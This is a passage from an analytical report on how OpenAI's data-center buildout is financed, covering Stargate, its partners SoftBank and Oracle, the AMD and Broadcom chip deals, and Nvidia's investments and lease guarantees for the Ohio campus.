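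SoftBank has meanwhile been expanding its chip business. It bought Ampere, which designs Arm-based server chips. Oracle, which owned part of Ampere, made a $2.7 billion gain on the sale.

SoftBank's majority ownership of Arm explains Arm's place on the January list better than its technology does, though the evidence is circumstantial because no public document explains the choice. SoftBank was a lead partner and co-signed the announcement, which gave Arm no task. The case for technology rests on the Grace chips and on Haas's remarks. But if being essential to Nvidia's systems was enough, the list should also have included TSMC, which manufactures Nvidia's chips. The list also left out Crusoe, which was already building Abilene.

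### OpenAI as a tenant

The plan in January 2025 was for OpenAI to take operational responsibility for a company that would build its data centers. By April 2026 Epoch AI was tracking seven US sites with a planned total of more than 9 gigawatts. Oracle was to own the hardware at five sites and SoftBank at the other two, and OpenAI was to use all seven.

That August, OpenAI signed a 20-year lease for another campus, in Ohio. SoftBank's subsidiary SB Energy will own and operate the campus, and Nvidia is financially backing its first part (Deutscher (2026), in *OpenAI leases 10-gigawatt AI data center campus from SoftBank’s SB Energy*).

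OpenAI and SoftBank seem never to have set up the separate Stargate company in the form they announced. It reportedly had no staff as of February 2026. ServerNews attributes delays partly to disputes among the partners over management and ownership. OpenAI and SoftBank have not publicly named a chief executive for the company, reported that it received the promised $100 billion or identified a US site that it owns.

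The name Stargate has changed meaning and now refers to data centers that OpenAI uses or plans to use, whoever pays to build them. In a joint announcement in September 2025, OpenAI, Oracle and SoftBank described Stargate as OpenAI's "overarching AI infrastructure platform" and counted projects with CoreWeave toward its total. OpenAI has also used the name for projects abroad, including in the United Arab Emirates.

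By renting, OpenAI avoids having to raise the whole construction cost itself, and it could walk away from the Abilene expansion before anyone finalized a lease. But it has taken on very large future bills, and it relies on Oracle and SoftBank being able to borrow.

### AMD and Broadcom

OpenAI has more control over its choice of chips, and in October 2025 it added two suppliers that were not on the January list. AMD, Nvidia's main competitor in graphics chips, agreed to supply OpenAI with 6 gigawatts of graphics chips over several years. It also gave OpenAI the right to buy up to 160 million AMD shares, about a tenth of the company, for a cent each. OpenAI earns this right in stages as it deploys the chips and AMD's share price reaches set targets.

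A week later OpenAI and Broadcom announced a plan for 10 gigawatts of AI chips. OpenAI would design the chips, and Broadcom would help develop them and supply networking equipment. The rollout was due to finish by the end of 2029. The two plans total 16 gigawatts, more than SoftBank's figure of 10 gigawatts for the original Stargate pledge.

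## How did Nvidia's chip supply turn into investment and guarantees?

Nvidia supplied OpenAI through cloud companies such as Oracle, while AMD and Broadcom competed for OpenAI's business. Between September 2025 and August 2026, Nvidia went from selling to those cloud companies to helping finance OpenAI.

### How Nvidia's systems reach OpenAI

Nvidia sells whole systems that combine graphics chips, general-purpose processors that use Arm's technology, and the networking that lets thousands of chips work on one job. In the quarter to 25 October 2026, Nvidia took in $115.8 billion, including $107.6 billion from data centers. It kept about 75 cents of each dollar after the cost of making its products.

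In February 2026, OpenAI's *Scaling AI for everyone* (2026) listed Microsoft, Oracle's OCI and CoreWeave as the clouds running its Nvidia systems. Nvidia (2026) explains in its quarterly report to July that cloud companies like these usually have to pay for the systems soon after delivery. OpenAI pays them over the years it uses the machines, so they cover the cost in the meantime, as Oracle does at Abilene.

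Nvidia's finance chief, Colette Kress, told an investor conference in December 2025 that OpenAI "does want to go direct". Buying chips directly from Nvidia would save OpenAI the cloud companies' markup, but without those companies' money, OpenAI would have to find the cash itself or borrow it. Lenders charge more when a borrower has no strong credit rating. Nvidia has a strong credit rating and plenty of cash.

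### The $100 billion letter

On 22 September 2025, Nvidia and OpenAI announced a letter of intent, a signed statement of what they planned to agree. OpenAI would deploy at least 10 gigawatts of Nvidia systems, and Nvidia intended to invest up to $100 billion in OpenAI as each gigawatt was deployed (OpenAI, 2025). The first gigawatt was due in the second half of 2026, on Nvidia's Vera Rubin systems.

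At the full amount, OpenAI would have received $10 billion per gigawatt from Nvidia. In return, Nvidia would have made up to $500 billion in sales, or $50 billion per gigawatt, according to analysts' estimates reported by Roytburg (2025) in *Nvidia CFO admits the $100 billion OpenAI megadeal ‘still’ isn’t signed*. That looks too high, because SoftBank's figure for the whole of Stargate was also $50 billion per gigawatt, and some of that has to pay for land, buildings and power.

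Nvidia later made its own estimate for the Ohio campus where OpenAI has signed a lease. It expects each generation of its hardware there to bring in $150 billion to $200 billion, according to *Jensen Huang Faces Congress. Can Washington Afford to Take Him On?* (Averre, 2026). That is $19 billion to $25 billion per IT-gigawatt if the estimate covers all 8 IT-gigawatts planned for the site, or $35 billion to $47 billion if it covers only the 4.25 that Nvidia is backing so far.

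For every $10 billion invested, Nvidia might have sold $19 billion to $50 billion of equipment. At its usual margin, even $19 billion of sales would leave about $14 billion after production costs. Nvidia could therefore have lost the entire investment and still come out ahead, unless OpenAI would have bought the systems anyway, in which case the investment gained Nvidia only the shares.

None of this was binding. The companies wrote that they looked forward to "finalizing the details" in the coming weeks. Ten weeks later, Kress said at the same investor conference, "We still haven't completed a definitive agreement." Nvidia had also warned in a filing that there was "no assurance" that it would complete the investment, Roytburg reported. Kress added that Nvidia's forecast of about $500 billion in demand for its two newest generations of systems did not include the OpenAI deal. Nvidia's shares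 had risen 4 percent on the September news.

### The $30 billion stake

On 27 February 2026, OpenAI announced $110 billion of new investment, including $30 billion from Nvidia. The round valued OpenAI at $730 billion before the new money, so Nvidia's $30 billion would buy about 3.6 percent of the company, or slightly less once further investors joined. Microsoft held about 27 percent in October 2025.

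This purchase seems to have replaced the letter. In its announcement, OpenAI did not mention the $100 billion or tie Nvidia's money to gigawatts. It said separately that it would use 3 gigawatts of Nvidia capacity for inference and 2 gigawatts of Vera Rubin systems for training, which together make up half of the 10 gigawatts in the letter. OpenAI did not say who would buy the hardware, so it might still have been renting much of it from cloud companies.

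Under the new, simpler arrangement, OpenAI no longer had to finish a data center to get the next installment, and Nvidia risked less than a third of the original sum. But Nvidia gave up the condition that would have stopped its payments if OpenAI stopped building.

An investment in a funding round is normally a firmer promise than a letter of intent, though the companies did not publish the contract. Nvidia's accounts do not show whether it has paid the full $30 billion, because they combine its share purchases into totals. In the six months to 26 July 2026, new investments added a net $31 billion to Nvidia's holdings in private companies. If OpenAI had received all $30 billion by then, Nvidia's net investment in all other private companies would have been only $1 billion. Nvidia still owed $25 billion on promised equity investments, some of them in AI model makers. It appears to have paid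 part of the $30 billion by July and owed the rest, but a large sale of other shares could also explain the numbers.

### The guarantees in Ohio

The Ohio campus, called PORTS-Pike, stands on and around a former uranium enrichment plant in Pike County. SB Energy, the SoftBank subsidiary, will build and own it. In July 2026 the press reported that Nvidia was considering a $250 billion guarantee for the site, plus $350 billion of financing for chips (Constantin (2026), in *Nvidia in talks to guarantee $250bn of OpenAI data centre debt*). By mid-August Reuters' *Nvidia scales back funding guarantee* (2026) put the expected guarantee below $120 billion. Nvidia (2026) announced the deal on 17 August, and its quarterly report nine days later gave the terms:

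| Term | What Nvidia agreed to |
|---|---|
| Maximum | $105 billion in total |
| Capacity | About 4.25 IT-GW, in nine phases |
| Leases | 20 years for each phase, with an OpenAI affiliate as tenant |
| Start | Generally when a phase's lease begins; Nvidia expects the first phase in its fiscal 2029, which starts at the end of January 2028 |
| What triggers payment | Certain defaults by the tenant |
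| What it covers | Defined parts of the rent and power bills |
| What ends it | OpenAI earns a satisfactory credit rating, the lease runs out, or certain other events |
| What Nvidia gets | Only Nvidia AI systems on the site, with limited exceptions |
| Option | Nvidia may choose to back about 3.8 IT-GW more |

The guarantee works like a parent co-signing a lease. SB Energy has to spend heavily on the site, its electricity supply and the buildings without their computers, which the industry calls "land, power and shell". Lenders will want to know that OpenAI, the tenant, can pay for 20 years. OpenAI cannot yet show them a strong credit rating, so Nvidia promises to cover part of the bills if OpenAI defaults.

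Nvidia's exposure grows as phases open and then shrinks as OpenAI pays its rent. If the nine phases were equal, each would add at most $11.7 billion. If each phase's guarantee then fell in equal yearly steps, Nvidia would owe at most about $8.8 billion on a phase if OpenAI defaulted after five years. The actual schedule may differ considerably, since Nvidia has disclosed only that the amount should decline over the lease.

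The cap comes to $24.7 billion per IT-gigawatt. If the $250 billion under discussion in July was for the full 8 IT-gigawatts, that was about $31 billion per IT-gigawatt. In that case, most of the cut came from backing only roughly half the campus, and the rest came from backing a smaller amount per IT-gigawatt. If Nvidia used its option at the cap's rate, it would add about $94 billion and bring the total close to $200 billion.

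Unlike the letter of September 2025, the guarantees are signed contracts, but they concern buildings that do not exist yet. Nvidia owes nothing on a phase until SB Energy has it ready and the lease has begun.

In return for this risk, Nvidia gets a very large site where OpenAI cannot install many chips from AMD or Broadcom. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said in the announcement that OpenAI could upgrade the campus "repeatedly with each new generation", and each upgrade would be another large sale for Nvidia. OpenAI still needs money for the chips, which the guarantee does not cover. The August announcement did not include the chip financing that the press had reported in July.

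Nvidia also agreed to invest $1.5 billion in SB Energy, OpenAI's landlord at the site, which already had SoftBank and OpenAI as investors. The deal would make Nvidia a part-owner of both SB Energy and its tenant, OpenAI, as well as the supplier of nearly all the AI hardware on the site.

### Is the financing circular?

Critics call arrangements like these circular financing. Nvidia invests in OpenAI, OpenAI spends the money on computing from a company such as Oracle, that company buys Nvidia systems, and Nvidia reports the sale as revenue. Each purchase may be genuine, but outsiders can no longer tell how much Nvidia would sell if its customers had to get all their money elsewhere.

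Critics can point to several figures in Nvidia's accounts. By July 2026, Nvidia held $99 billion of equity investments. It spent $42.4 billion on shares in six months, equal to 24 percent of its revenue over the same period. Gains on its shareholdings added $23.7 billion to its pre-tax profit, about a sixth of the total.

The clearest circular arrangement is between Nvidia and cloud companies that buy its systems, and it does not involve OpenAI by name. Nvidia has promised up to $36 billion to rent computing from these companies, typically over six years. They can take the capacity back and sell it to someone else at a better price, which reduces Nvidia's commitment. Because Nvidia is effectively promising to be the customer if there is no other, its hardware sales to these companies are weaker evidence of demand than ordinary orders would be.

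But the sums are too small to explain most of Nvidia's sales. Even if every dollar it spent on shares in those six months had come back as orders, about three quarters of its revenue would have come from elsewhere. More than half of its data center sales went to the largest cloud companies, which Nvidia expects to keep securing their own sites without its help. However, some of those companies were buying for OpenAI, so their orders depended partly on OpenAI.

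Nvidia defended its approach in its July-quarter report, writing that AI model makers have "significant demand" for computing but lack "investment-grade financing capacity". It added that it commits to sites only when it can see that customers want them. In August it also signed preliminary agreements with several large investors to raise more than $500 billion for AI infrastructure. The investors would judge the projects for themselves, but Nvidia might still promise to support the value of the used hardware in some projects.

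The defense is plausible about demand but weaker about risk. Lenders hesitate over a 20-year lease to OpenAI because they doubt it can pay for that long, and Nvidia's guarantee shifts part of that risk to Nvidia without removing it. If OpenAI failed, Nvidia would owe money on the guarantees, its OpenAI shares would fall in value, and it would sell fewer systems, probably to other AI companies too. Nvidia can afford a lot of this, since $105 billion is less than five months of profit at the rate of the October 2026 quarter, but its profits would presumably be lower in a year when OpenAI defaulted.

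The guarantees could tie Nvidia to OpenAI's finances into the late 2040s, which seems a better reason to worry about these deals than the suspicion that OpenAI's demand is fake. The guarantees have not yet produced any sales that could inflate Nvidia's revenue.

### After the November results

As of 25 October 2026, Nvidia had made no payments on any guarantee, and its maximum exposure was $118 billion, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Had Made No Guarantee Payments as of Oct. 25* (2026). The lack of payments offers little reassurance about OpenAI, because the first Ohio lease was still more than a year from starting. Up to $105 billion of the exposure is linked to OpenAI, which leaves about $13 billion for other partners. In July that figure had been $3.5 billion.

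Nvidia was still adding guarantees while its management was talking about caution. On 17 November, Kress told analysts that Nvidia was "taking a very strong look" at which companies it would help with financing. She was interim chief executive for the 11 days between Huang's resignation and his return. The companies with the most to lose from a stricter policy are the "neoclouds", smaller cloud businesses that mainly rent out AI chips and often need help to borrow.

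Kress also said that Nvidia's guarantees apply only once a project's financing, land, power and chip purchases are under way, and that this clarified existing terms without changing them (Technopolis News' *Nvidia spells out when its data-center loan guarantees apply* (2026)). The written terms for the Ohio campus are stricter, because a guarantee generally starts only with the lease.

Technopolis News also relays reports that Kress cut the OpenAI guarantee from $250 billion to $105 billion, although Huang wanted bigger deals. Huang's return might therefore loosen the policy again. However, *'I don't even need you guys'* (Dina, 2026) cites a Wall Street Journal report that Huang had already begun to pull back on financing before he resigned.

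### Has the first gigawatt arrived?

The letter of intent set a target of one gigawatt of Vera Rubin systems for OpenAI in the second half of 2026. The systems are on time. Nvidia began production shipments in the quarter that ended in October, and the largest cloud companies had them working in about a month, half the time the previous generation took, according to Kerravala (2026), in *What we learned from Nvidia's first earnings call without Jensen Huang*.

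OpenAI almost certainly did not have a full gigawatt of Vera Rubin systems by the end of that quarter. Shilov (2026) reports in *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion* that Vera Rubin brought in $20 billion from all customers combined. That is about one gigawatt worldwide at the lowest estimate of Nvidia's sales per gigawatt, $19 billion, and barely half a gigawatt at $35 billion or more.

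Shipments have continued since then, but on 20 November Oracle was still waiting to deliver its first Vera Rubin racks to Shackelford. Abilene runs on the older Blackwell chips. A full gigawatt by the end of December therefore looks unlikely. OpenAI could still claim to have met a looser version of the target, because the September 2025 announcement also describes it as a "first phase" coming online, without specifying the size of that phase.
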